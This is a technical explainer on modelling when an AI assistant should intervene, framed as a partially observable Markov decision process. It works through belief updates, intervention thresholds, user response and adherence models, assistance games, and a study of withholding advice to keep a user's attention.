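# Modelling human-AI interaction as a partially observable Markov decision process, and estimating how people respond

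## What is a partially observable Markov decision process?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of making a sequence of decisions when part of the situation is hidden. The theory comes from operations research, and AI researchers adopted it for problems such as steering a robot through an office building when its sensors cannot reliably tell corridors apart. The same model describes an AI assistant that must decide when to speak up. The hidden part is then the user's state, such as whether they are paying attention, need help, or have begun to ignore the assistant. The assistant must estimate this state from what the user does and plan based on that estimate, so the quality of its plan depends on how accurately it models the user.

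Here, the assistant is an AI system that decides whether, when and how to intervene, and the user is the person it helps. An intervention is any act directed at the user, such as a reminder, an alert or advice.

### States, actions, transitions and rewards

Suppose an assistant on an office computer can show its user a prompt but has no direct way to tell whether the user is paying attention to the screen. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard definitions, and this example can illustrate all of them.

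The *states* are the ways the world can be. In this example, the user is either attentive or inattentive. The *actions* are what the assistant can do, which here is prompt or stay silent. The *transition function*, written T(s, a, s′), gives the probability of each next state s′ when the assistant takes action a in state s. The *reward* R(s, a) is the expected immediate payoff of that action in that state. Suppose an accepted prompt adds 1, every prompt, accepted or not, subtracts 0.5 for the interruption, and silence gives 0. The rest of the model fits in a small table.

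| User now | Accepts a prompt | Attentive at the next step | Expected reward of prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Inattentive | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |

So far, the user's chance of being attentive at the next step is the same whether or not the assistant prompts. In a more realistic model, prompting would change that chance, so the transition function would include the user's reactions.

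"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is a strong assumption to make about people. A user who has had five useless prompts this morning will react differently from one who has had none, so the modeller must either add something like annoyance to the state or accept a wrong prediction.

Rewards arrive over many steps, and the assistant usually adds them up using a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the discounted sum equals the expected total reward if the interaction has a probability 1 − γ of ending at each step. With γ = 0.95, a common choice, the interaction lasts 20 steps on average. *Aura* (2026), for instance, describes a system that adapts a language model's replies to users who may be engaged, confused, frustrated or bored, and the system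 plans with γ = 0.95 and a small penalty for each intervention. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that act unasked, that the value of γ means little unless the length of a step is also specified. Twenty steps take 20 minutes if each step is a minute long, but 20 days if each is a day long.

### Observations and belief

If the assistant could see the user's attention directly, the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process, and a *policy* could name an action for each state. Here it sees only *observations*, which are whether the user accepts or ignores the prompt. Each observation is evidence about the state, and the assistant combines this evidence into a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. With two states, the belief can be written as one number, because the two probabilities sum to one.

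Suppose the assistant's belief that the user is attentive is 0.6. The assistant prompts the user, who ignores it. The probability that the user is attentive and ignores the prompt is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the probability that the user is inattentive and ignores it is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The overall probability of an ignored prompt is the sum of these, 0.38, so the updated belief that the user is attentive is 0.06 / 0.38, or about 0.16.

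That figure describes the moment of the prompt. By the next step the user may have changed, so the assistant applies the transition function: 0.16 × 0.8 + 0.84 × 0.3 = 0.38. (That 0.38 turns up twice is a coincidence.) Had the user accepted, the same arithmetic would have given 0.87 and then 0.74. In general, after action a and observation o,

$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,O(s,a,o)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}$$

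where O(s, a, o) is the probability of the observation. Kaelbling and colleagues attach the observation to the state reached after the action, whereas here the reply depends on the state in which the prompt arrived. They note that the two forms can express the same problems.

If the assistant now stays silent, it learns nothing, but its belief still moves from 0.38 to 0.49 to 0.54 and back towards 0.6, the level at which as many users become attentive as stop being attentive. Because a user's attention can change, old evidence about it becomes less informative over time, at a rate set by the transition function.

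The assistant has to keep the probability itself, not just the likelier state. "Attentive" is the best guess whether its probability is 0.55 or 0.95, but the best action can differ. The assistant needs to keep only this belief, which Kaelbling and colleagues call a sufficient statistic, because once it has computed the belief correctly, no further detail of past prompts and replies would improve the estimate. A policy for a POMDP is therefore a rule that gives an action for every belief.

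### Acting one step at a time

The simplest such rule compares the expected payoff of intervening now with that of doing nothing. For AI assistants, it goes back to Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) credits that line of work with an early and direct statement of the timing question. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that read a Microsoft Outlook user's incoming email and offered to set up appointments. It used the text of a message to estimate the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the user has this goal and whether the program acts, and each has a utility. The program should act when the expected utility of acting exceeds that of not acting.

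Setting the two expected utilities equal gives a threshold. Let B be the advantage of acting over not acting when the user has the goal, and C the advantage of not acting when the user lacks it. Then the program should act when

$$p > p^{*} = \frac{C}{B + C}$$

In the office example, attention takes the place of the goal, B is 0.4 and C is 0.3, so the assistant should prompt whenever its belief exceeds 0.43. It prompts when its belief is 0.6, but not after one ignored prompt lowers that belief to 0.38.

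Horvitz added a third option, asking the user, which bothers them less than an unwanted action but helps less than a wanted one. There are then two probability thresholds, and the system does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one. The utilities also depend on circumstances. For example, an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating deeply, which raises the threshold for acting. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) estimated a probability for each of a dozen or so states of attention, from focused writing to casual conversation, and used these to calculate the average disruption an alert would cause. Their system sends an alert when its value outweighs that disruption.

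Rules of this kind are still in use. In *PRISM*, by Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), an agent intervenes when the estimated probability that the user will accept help passes a threshold. The threshold is calculated from the penalty for a false alarm, the penalty for missed help and the estimated probability that the user needs help. With equal penalties, it is 0.5 if the user certainly needs help and 0.67 if the probability of need is 50%. The method depends on accurate probability estimates. When Fu and colleagues tested thresholds without the rest of their system, a fixed threshold of 0.5 reached an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 81%, against 70% for the threshold that varied with need. They attribute this to badly calibrated estimates of need.

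Someone also has to decide how much an interruption counts against the agent. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a study of how often agents should question their users, scores a session as its reward minus a weight times the attention it used. The paper acknowledges that this weight differs between users and is unknown in advance, so it reports the weight at which two policies score equally and leaves the choice between them to whoever knows the user.

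### What a one-step rule leaves out

Even with the right penalty, a rule based only on the current step can lead to mistakes, and the office example shows them in both directions.

Suppose first that the assistant has a single message, which will keep its value, and one chance to deliver it. The belief is 0.45, above the threshold of 0.43, so under the one-step rule the assistant prompts, for an expected gain of 0.015. But attention is recovering. After one silent step, the belief will be 0.525 and the discounted gain 0.064. The best plan is to wait four steps, which yields 0.092, about six times as much as prompting at once. In the survey's formulation, Tang and colleagues explicitly include the option to observe further and intervene later in the value of silence.

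Horvitz's LookOut waited before making an offer, for longer or shorter depending on the length of the message. Achlioptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, later worked out how long an alert should wait for a busy user. Their logs of 113 Microsoft employees contained 4,803 busy spells, which lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within a minute or two. If busy spells end at a constant rate, a message that loses value steadily should wait until the user is free when each second of delay does less than about 1/43 as much harm as an interruption, and should otherwise go out at once.

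Now suppose instead that the assistant has a fresh prompt to offer at each of two steps, and the belief is 0.42. Under the one-step rule, the assistant stays silent, because prompting now has an expected value of −0.006. But the assistant also learns from the user's reply. If the user accepts, the belief at the next step is 0.68 and a second prompt is well worth sending. If the user ignores the prompt, the belief is 0.34 and the assistant can skip the second one. Prompting now and using the reply to decide whether to prompt again has an expected value of 0.077 over the two steps, compared with 0.054 for staying silent now and prompting later.

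Prompts can also affect the user's later attention. Suppose they are tiring, so that an attentive user remains attentive with probability 0.6 after a prompt instead of 0.8. At a belief of 0.6, a prompt gains 0.12 immediately. It also lowers the chance of attention at the next step from 0.60 to 0.48, which reduces the value of a prompt sent then by 0.08, two thirds of the immediate gain. No single fixed penalty for interruption can capture this harm, because it depends on how much the assistant will need the user's attention later. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, use this point to distinguish their POMDP from Horvitz's approach. The older rules need an explicit penalty for too much advice, whereas the POMDP's planning already accounts for the help that a disengaged user would no longer take.

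All of these considerations sit in one equation, for the value V of a belief b under the best policy:

$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, V(b_{a,o}) \Big]$$

The first sum is the immediate gain. The second averages future value over what the assistant may observe, with b_{a,o} as the updated belief in each case. The transition function inside that update captures how the action affects the user, and the different beliefs produced by different observations capture what the assistant learns. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the model does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does some of both. With γ = 0, the second sum vanishes and Horvitz's rule remains. *PASK* (2026) states a proactive assistant's objective as a discounted sum of one-step scores, each measuring help minus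 a weighted interruption penalty. This objective is sound, but an assistant pursues it properly only if it also predicts how intervening now will change the user later.

### Computing a policy

The two-step comparison above is a small *forward search*. From the current belief, the method tries each action, works through each possible observation, updates the belief, and repeats to a chosen depth. It then picks the action with the best discounted total. Steyvers and Mayer solve their model this way, after dividing the user's engagement, a continuous quantity, into 20 levels. Deeper searches quickly become difficult because the number of paths multiplies at every step. In the office example, each step has three branches (silence, a prompt accepted, a prompt ignored), so ten steps make 59,049 paths and twenty steps make about 3.5 billion.

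Exact methods solve for all beliefs at once. The value of any fixed conditional plan, such as "prompt, and prompt again only if the user accepts", is a straight line when plotted against the belief, so the best achievable value at each belief is given by the highest line. But the number of plans grows quickly. The office example allows 6 plans over two steps, 42 over three, 1,806 over four and more than three million over five. Most of these plans are not the best choice at any belief, and a good algorithm discards them early or never generates them. Kaelbling and colleagues devised such an algorithm but still found it impractical beyond roughly 15 states and 15 observations. A model of a user easily exceeds that limit, since four traits with five levels each make 625 states.

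Long-established methods solve the fully observed problem in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for problems of that class, so faster computers help only to a limited extent. *Point-based methods* compute the best value and its slope only at a sample of beliefs that the assistant is likely to reach, then use the resulting lines to estimate the value at all other beliefs. This makes it possible to handle far larger problems, but the policy is only approximate.

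Most research on adaptive assistance uses models much simpler than a POMDP. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found that only 10 modelled uncertainty about the human and only 11 observed people for more than one episode.

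## How does a person's behaviour enter the transition function?

An assistant that gives advice usually affects the task only through the user, who reads the advice and then acts. The transition function depends only on the current state and the assistant's action, so the modeller accounts for the user's action by averaging over everything the user might do.

### Averaging over the user's actions

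Let s be the state of the task, a the assistant's action (an intervention or silence) and h the action the user then takes. The modeller needs the probability that the user takes h in that situation, and the probability that the task then moves to s′. Multiplying the two, and adding up over all the actions open to the user, gives the transition function:

$$T(s,a,s') = \sum_{h} \Pr(h \mid s,a)\,\Pr(s' \mid s,h)$$

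The first factor is the response model. Summing over h, which statisticians call marginalisation, removes h and makes the user part of an environment that reacts to the assistant with certain probabilities. The modeller averages the reward over h in the same way.

Suppose the user has a right and a wrong action to choose from, and the assistant can recommend the right one.

| User's action | Probability without advice | Probability with advice | Chance that it finishes the task |
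|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Without advice, the user finishes the task with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. With advice, the probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The gain of 0.21 is the change in the user's behaviour (0.3) times the difference the choice makes to the probability of finishing (0.7), so advice helps little if either number is small.

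The 0.8 is an adherence level, as defined in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's model, the user has a fixed policy, which may be poor. At each step the assistant either recommends an action or defers. If it defers, the user follows their own policy. If it recommends an action, the user takes it with probability θ, which may depend on the state and on the advice. A user who rejects the advice chooses among the other actions in the same proportions as under their own policy. For example, suppose the user's policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the assistant recommends the first and θ is 0.8, the probabilities become 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08.

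This θ is the total probability that the user takes the advised action, including cases in which they would have taken it anyway. "80% adherence" could also mean that 80% of users follow the advice while the rest decide as they would without it. The right action would then have probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the user would finish the task with probability 0.83 instead of 0.76. Modellers therefore need to check which of the two an adherence figure measures before using it in another study's model.

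The definition also has an odd consequence. Take a user who would choose the right action 95% of the time unaided. With θ still at 0.8, recommending that very action lowers the chance of finishing from 0.865 to 0.76. People seldom do worse because someone agrees with them, so the modeller should let θ rise in states where the user already knows what to do. Otherwise the assistant will stay silent there for the wrong reason. (Chen and colleagues give it a better reason in a variant that charges a fixed penalty for each piece of advice.)

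Separating the person from the task also reduces the amount of data needed. If the modeller already knows how the task responds and what the user does unaided, only θ remains to be learned. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of episodes their method needs grows at most with the square of the episode length, compared with the cube for a general-purpose method that ignores this structure.

In *AvE* (2020), by contrast, the assistant knows neither the user's goal nor the user's policy. Because the policy is unknown, the method includes the effects of the user's actions in an unknown transition function. The assistant tries to keep the user able to affect what happens next, and learns what to do by trial and error. This avoids the need to specify a response model, but a learner that sees only outcomes cannot separate the effect of the person's behaviour from that of the task. A completion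 rate of 0.76 could also come from an adherence of 0.7 and a right action that never fails. In that case the designer should make the advice more persuasive, whereas in the original example improving the action itself would also help.

### A user who changes

A fixed θ has no memory. The user follows the hundredth piece of advice as readily as the first, however the other ninety-nine turned out. To model a user who changes, the modeller adds a hidden user state u, such as engagement or fatigue, and gives it dynamics of its own:

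$$T\big((s,u),a,(s',u')\big) = \sum_{h} \Pr(h \mid s,u,a)\,\Pr(s' \mid s,h)\,\Pr(u' \mid u,a,h,s')$$

The first factor describes how the user acts, and the last describes how the user changes. A separate observation function describes what the assistant sees.

Suppose that some users are receptive and follow advice with probability 0.8, while others ignore it and choose the right action half the time. With advice, receptive users complete the task with probability 0.76 and the others with probability 0.55. If the assistant's belief that this user is receptive is 0.6, the probability of completion after advice is 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.676. If the assistant then sees the user take the wrong action, its belief falls to 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. If it sees only that the task is unfinished, its belief falls only to 0.44, because the right action sometimes fails too. If it stays silent, it learns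 nothing about which kind of user this is, because both kinds behave the same way without advice.

The user can also change. If a receptive user who follows advice and fails anyway stops listening permanently, each piece of advice loses 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of those still receptive, even though the advice was right every time. After ten pieces, only 43% are still listening. To calculate this, the modeller has to know that the same user both followed the advice and failed. Averaging over the user's actions separately for the task and the user would lose that connection, so a single sum covers both.

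*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) builds a complete model of this kind around forgetting. A simulated user looks at an object in one room of a maze and must then walk to the exit that shows the same object. At every step, the user forgets each stored sighting of the object with a fixed probability, called the user's decay rate. The assistant sees the maze and the user's moves, but not the user's memory or decay rate. It can stay silent, remind the user of something they saw earlier, or suggest a move, and both kinds of hint carry a penalty.

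The two hints enter the formula in different places. A suggested move affects the user's action but not their memory. The user takes it when unsure what to do and otherwise ignores it. A reminder changes the user's state by restoring the lost memory, and the user then decides how to use it. This difference shapes the policy the assistant learned. The assistant rarely intervened for users with a decay rate of 0.3 or less, gave many more hints of both kinds between 0.4 and 0.8, and relied more on suggested moves from 0.9 upwards, because those users would forget a reminder at once. It tended to give hints just before the user had to choose an exit.

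These users forgot exactly as the assistant's model predicted, and they always believed a reminder. The experiment therefore shows that planning works when the response model has the right form, but it does not show whether people respond to reminders this way.

An assistant can also act on the task without addressing the user, for example by reordering a menu. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) divide an assistive interface into an active assistant and a passive part that the user sees and works on. Their assistant helps by reconfiguring the passive part. The middle factor in the formula then depends on a as well as h.

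### The same factoring in dialogue systems

Designers of telephone booking systems used this structure early. In 2007 Jason Williams and Steve Young split the hidden state of a dialogue into the caller's goal, the caller's latest action (what they meant by their last utterance) and the history of the conversation. A user-goal model gives the probability that the goal changes after the system's last action, and a user-action model gives the probability of each reply, given the goal and what the system just asked. These two models correspond to the "how the user changes" and "how the user acts" terms in the formula above.

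A spoken dialogue system has to infer even the user's action, because it has only a sound recording and a speech recogniser that makes mistakes. The system described in *Modelling User Behaviour in the HIS-POMDP Dialogue Manager* updates its belief using the recogniser's whole list of guesses and their confidence scores.

Suppose the system's belief is 0.6 that a caller wants to go to Austin and 0.4 that they want Boston. It asks "Austin?", and the recogniser scores the reply as 0.7 "no" and 0.3 "yes". In the user-action model, callers answer such questions correctly 90% of the time. Treating the scores as likelihoods, the weight for Austin is 0.6 × (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.204 and the weight for Boston is 0.4 × (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.264, so the belief in Boston rises to 0.56. With a belief this close to even, the system has reason to ask again, whereas a system that acted only on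 the top guess would book Boston.

The problem is still large after factoring. A booking with five details, each with twenty possible values, has 3.2 million possible goals. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) report in their review of the field, *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, that exact models are computationally intractable.

### From an assistance game to a POMDP

So far we have modelled the user as a source of probabilities, but in an *assistance game* the user is a second player. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. Solving the game means finding a good pair of policies, one for each player.

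Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that once the human policy is fixed, finding the assistant's best response to it is the same as solving a POMDP. Fixing the policy means specifying the probability of each human action for every state and goal. Only the assistant then has choices to make, so the game becomes a one-player problem. The goal becomes a part of the hidden state that never changes. Averaging over the human's actions gives the transition function and the reward, and each action the assistant sees becomes an observation about the goal.

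Laidlaw and colleagues use this reduction at scale. Their assistant helps a player build a house in the block-building game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of about 10^400 structures. They trained a simulated builder to imitate people and then held it fixed. Working alone, the builder completed 71% of the house on average, using 200 actions (placing or breaking blocks). They first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns a policy directly from rewards. With that assistant, the builder did about as well as it had alone, completing 72% with 203 actions. With AssistanceZero, which trains a network to predict the human's next actions and plans with those predictions, the builder completed 80% with 158 actions.

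That contrast favours an explicit response model, although the two methods also differ in other ways. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because the shared reward also depends on what the human does, which adds noise that obscures the effect of the assistant's own actions. Their PPO assistant learned early that placing blocks tended to lower its reward, and it ended up building almost nothing.

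### When the response depends on the policy

The reduction is valid only if the human policy stays the same whichever policy the assistant adopts. Suppose a designer measures an adherence of 0.8 when an assistant speaks once a day, and a planner uses that number to conclude that the assistant should speak every few minutes. If adherence then drops to 0.55, the user finishes the task with probability 0.585, compared with 0.55 without advice. This gain of 0.035 is one sixth of what the model predicted.

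Whether a POMDP can represent this depends on why the user reacts differently. If adherence fell because of the prompts the user has already received, the modeller can add the interaction history to the state, and the human policy is fixed again. The state may become very large, but the reduction still holds. The reduction fails when the user responds to something outside that history. A user who has read that the assistant warns of every serious error will take its silence as approval, while a user who has not read this won't. The state and the assistant's action are the same in both cases, but the users differ in what they believe the assistant would have done if there had been a serious error.

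An assistant can handle users who are still learning about the task, provided that its model includes the learning. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a simulated user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results, while the assistant sees the choices but not the payoffs. With the correct model of how the user learns, the assistant improved results for most of the learning rules tested. An assistant that assumed the user already knew the best option and sometimes slipped could do worse than no assistant, because it treated early experiments as settled preferences.

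People also learn about the machine. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested this with an autonomous car that tried to slow down a human driver in a simulator. The car planned as if the driver would always respond to a given manoeuvre in the same way. Each participant met it 12 times in each of three settings: a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. At first people gave way. By the end, the 45 online participants chose to pass the car significantly more often, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. The 10 people who drove with a steering wheel and pedals got significantly further along the road in all three settings. They had practised beforehand until they reached expert scores, so improved driving skill is unlikely to explain the change.

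The car's objective conflicted with the driver's, since participants scored points for the progress it acted to prevent. People have more reason to work around an opponent than a helper, so their response to a useful assistant may well be steadier than it was here.

To capture the adaptation, Sagheb and colleagues add two hidden quantities to the state. One is the driver's current strategy, for example aggressive or defensive. The other is the rule by which the driver revises that strategy after each encounter, and this rule can change in response to the car. In a test with 20 drivers who each completed 180 drives, a car that planned with this model held drivers back more than either of two cars that assumed fixed responses. Drivers also found that car harder to predict.

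In a related test, a drone repeatedly crossed the paths of 11 people. It switched at random between giving way early and giving way late so that people could not work out its rule, and it had to back off less than a drone with a constant rule. This is a poor remedy for an assistant, because the user usually needs to understand when and why it speaks.

### Users who act in order to be understood

A user who knows the assistant is watching may choose actions for what they reveal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show what an assistant loses by ignoring this. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot must work out which of two shapes the person wants. At one point, shape A requires the next block to go at the side, while for shape B the side and the top are equally good.

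Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.25 in shape A and assumes that the person builds without thinking about what the robot will infer. Someone who wants A always places the block at the side, and someone who wants B does so half the time. If the block goes at the side, the belief in A becomes 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4. The robot still finishes B, which is the wrong shape for a person who wants A. If the person puts the block on top, the robot becomes more certain of B. Whenever the initial belief in A is below one third, a person who wants A cannot stop the robot from finishing B.

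A person who understands this robot would behave differently. Someone who wants B would put the block on top to make that goal clear, so a block at the side would come to mean A. A robot that expects this behaviour can infer the goal after one move. The meaning of an action then depends on the person's whole policy, because interpreting it requires knowing what the person would have done with the other goal. The paper proves that, for a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning (the person anticipates a naive robot, and the robot anticipates that person) gives the best pair of policies.

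But a robot that wrongly assumes people are signalling can do worse than the naive robot. If people are just building, it still reads every block at the side as a request for A. With the same starting belief, it builds the wrong shape in 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of cases, while the naive robot, which always builds B, is wrong in 25%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised this objection. They reply that a robot that looks for signals at least gives the person a way to steer it, whatever it believed at the start. That argument is good when the user can find out how the assistant interprets their actions, but weak for a first encounter.

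### Cutting off the regress

When a person models the assistant and the assistant models the person, there is no obvious depth at which to stop. *Interactive POMDPs*, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, include this regress in the state. Each agent's hidden state contains possible models of the other agent, including that agent's beliefs, which may themselves be about the first agent. In practice the modeller stops at some finite depth. The lowest level is a user who ignores the assistant, and each level above is a best response to the one below. Each added level applies the marginalisation formula again, with a more sophisticated human policy held fixed. The block-building robot is a short hierarchy of this kind. The assistant must track beliefs about beliefs, which adds to the difficulty of solving a plain POMDP, already a hard problem.

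*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) ends the regress by simplifying what the person expects of the machine. The machine proposes an action, and the person sees it and either allows it or overrides it at some loss of utility. The person assumes that from the next step on, the machine will do what they would have done. They therefore override only if their own best action beats the proposed one by more than the loss from overriding. To predict this, the machine needs the person's beliefs, values and loss from overriding, but not the person's theory of the machine.

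Their example is a self-driving car taking someone to a vegan restaurant. The passenger wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation at close range, which the model represents as inconsistent discounting of the future. On the shortest route, they would take the wheel and stop for a doughnut. A car that predicts this can propose a detour early. The detour takes two steps longer, but the passenger may accept it because saving two steps is not worth the effort of taking control. In simulations, the machine nudged people this way when their costs allowed it. However, the model assumes that the passenger trusts the car afresh on every trip. The drivers in the study by Sagheb and colleagues changed their behaviour within a dozen encounters, so the assumption suits a single journey better than a daily commute.

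Another option is to let both the person and the assistant learn, rather than have the assistant plan against a fixed response model. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a person and an assistant who play the same game many times. They measure *assistance regret*, the gap between what the pair earned and what the best pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. They give the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for this setting. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but their sequence must be fixed before play begins. If preferences can instead shift in response to play, the paper proves that there are fundamental limits to how well any assistant can learn to help.

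## When should an assistant withhold advice to keep a user's attention?

A driver who parks in their own garage every evening does not need a collision warning each time. If the car gives one anyway, the driver may learn to ignore warnings, including the rare one that matters. Steyvers and Mayer use this example to motivate a small model in which advice helps now but can make the user less attentive to later advice. The assistant therefore has a reason to stay silent on tasks the user can manage alone. Steyvers and Mayer do not mention that the best decision in this model does not depend on how engaged the user is, even though the assistant tracks engagement.

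### The model

At each step the user makes one decision, which is right or wrong. The task is familiar or unfamiliar, and the assistant can see which. The kind of task changes between steps with probability φ. The user's unaided accuracy, α, depends only on the kind of task. By default it is 1 for familiar tasks and 0.3 for unfamiliar ones.

The assistant either gives advice, which is always right, or stays silent. Engagement, θ, is the probability that the user follows the advice. A user who ignores the advice or receives none is right with probability α, so the chance of a right decision with advice is θ + (1 − θ)α. On an unfamiliar task where α = 0.3, a user with θ = 0.5 is right 65% of the time with advice and 30% without.

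Engagement then changes at a rate η, which is 0.3 by default:

| Assistant | Outcome | Engagement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | User is right, and would have been right alone | θ(1 − η) |
| Advises | User follows and is right, but would have been wrong alone | θ + η(1 − θ) |
| Advises | User ignores the advice and is wrong | θ + η(1 − θ) |
| Silent | User is right | θ |
| Silent | User is wrong | θ + η(1 − θ) |

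Redundant advice therefore cuts the user's engagement by 30%, while any task on which the user needed help moves θ 30% of the way to 1.

To apply these rules, users must know what they would have decided without the advice, and Steyvers and Mayer assume that they do. The assistant sees only the task and whether the decision was right, so it often cannot tell whether engagement rose or fell, which makes the problem a POMDP. Suppose θ is 0.5 and the user receives advice on an unfamiliar task and decides correctly. There is a 46% chance that they would have been right without the advice, in which case engagement has fallen to 0.35, and a 54% chance that they would have been wrong, in which case it has risen to 0.65. If they decide incorrectly despite the advice, engagement has certainly risen to 0.65.

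The reward is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, with a discount factor of 0.95. The assistant receives no penalty for interrupting and no reward for engagement itself, so engagement matters only because an engaged user will take its advice later. The policy comes from a forward search over 20 levels of engagement.

### What the simulations found

In the main simulation, familiar and unfamiliar tasks alternate in blocks of 20 for 100 steps, and the user starts fully engaged. Under the planned policy, the assistant gives no advice on familiar tasks, and the user makes 91% of decisions correctly, compared with 85% when the assistant always advises and 77% when it never does.

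If the assistant always advises, the equations make engagement a running average of how often the user has recently needed help. Twenty familiar tasks in a row bring it almost to zero, so the user ignores the first advice of the next unfamiliar block. Engagement then recovers quickly, averaging 0.58 after five unfamiliar tasks on its way to 0.70. This limits the harm from too much advice, but real people may recover more slowly. *Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026) found that people were slow to re-enable an assistant they had switched off.

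Chance can also move the score of a single 100-step run by about 3 points either way. The score of 77% without help suggests that the run began with a familiar block, which would make 60 of the 100 tasks familiar. With that mix, the equations predict average scores of 92% for the planned policy, 88% for constant advice and 72% for no help. The planned policy's real lead over constant advice in this setup is therefore probably closer to 4 points than 6.

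Steyvers and Mayer also compare the policies in a second setup, in which the kind of task switches with probability 0.1 at each step. Blocks of one kind last 10 steps on average, and half of all tasks are unfamiliar. The planned policy scores 86.6%, constant advice 83.6% and constant silence 65.1%. These scores are lower mainly because the tasks are harder, so they are not directly comparable with the 91%, 85% and 77% of the first setup.

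Neither simulation uses human data. The simulated users follow the same engagement rules that the assistant plans with, so the scores measure how much planning helps when the assistant has modelled the user correctly.

### Why the level of engagement drops out

A short calculation from the equations gives the best policy without a search, assuming only that a user who ignores advice makes exactly the decision they would have made alone.

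Consider the present task first. With advice, the user is right with probability θ + (1 − θ)α, and without it with probability α. Advising therefore gains

$$\theta(1-\alpha)$$

in expected accuracy.

Now consider engagement. If the user would have been wrong alone, engagement rises by the same amount whether or not the assistant speaks. If the user would have been right alone, which has probability α, silence leaves engagement at θ and advice reduces it by ηθ. Advising therefore costs

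$$\eta\alpha\theta$$

in expected engagement.

Both quantities are proportional to θ, so a half-engaged user gets half as much help from advice as a fully engaged user, and loses half as much engagement when the advice is redundant.

It remains to check that this holds over many steps, and the proof works backwards from the last one. At the last step the assistant should advise, and the expected accuracy is a straight-line function of θ. Suppose that the value of all later steps is also a straight line in θ, and let B be what one extra unit of engagement is expected to be worth at the next task. Advising now then beats silence by

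$$\theta\,\big[(1-\alpha)-\gamma\eta\alpha B\big]$$

The sign of this expression does not depend on θ. The same action is therefore best at every level of engagement, and the value one step earlier is again a straight line. The argument repeats for any number of steps. (B depends on the kind of task at hand, because that affects which task is likely to come next.)

If one action is best at every level of engagement, it is also best under any belief about engagement. Tracking engagement therefore adds nothing in this model, as written, because nothing the assistant learned about it would change what it should do.

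What remains is a rule of the kind that Horvitz proposed in 1999. Writing κ for γηB, the assistant should advise when

$$1-\alpha>\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}$$

The left side is the probability that the user needs help. The right side is Horvitz's threshold, with a benefit of 1 for necessary advice and a penalty of κ for redundant advice. κ comes from planning, so nobody has to set it by hand. But once someone has calculated κ for each kind of task, the assistant can follow a fixed rule without maintaining a belief or running a search.

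At the default settings, giving one piece of advice on a familiar task reduces a fully engaged user's later correct decisions by 0.38 and doesn't improve the current one. On an unfamiliar task, advice adds 0.70 correct decisions now and loses 0.16 later. The assistant should therefore advise only on unfamiliar tasks. Permanent silence is never the best policy, because preserving engagement is only useful if the assistant gives advice later.

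### Comparison with the published figures

Steyvers and Mayer varied one setting at a time. The table below gives their results for the second setup. The last column shows the best policy's long-run accuracy, derived above and calculated for this report from the equations.

| Setting | Planned policy | Steps with advice | Always advise | Never advise | Best policy, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
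| Defaults | 86.6% | 50% | 83.6% | 65.1% | 89.5% |
| Unfamiliar α = 0 | 92.8% | 50% | 87.5% | 50.5% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar α = 0.5 | 86.2% | 50% | 84.8% | 74.9% | 87.5% |
| Unfamiliar α = 0.7 | 89.4% | 50% | 88.9% | 85.0% | 89.5% |
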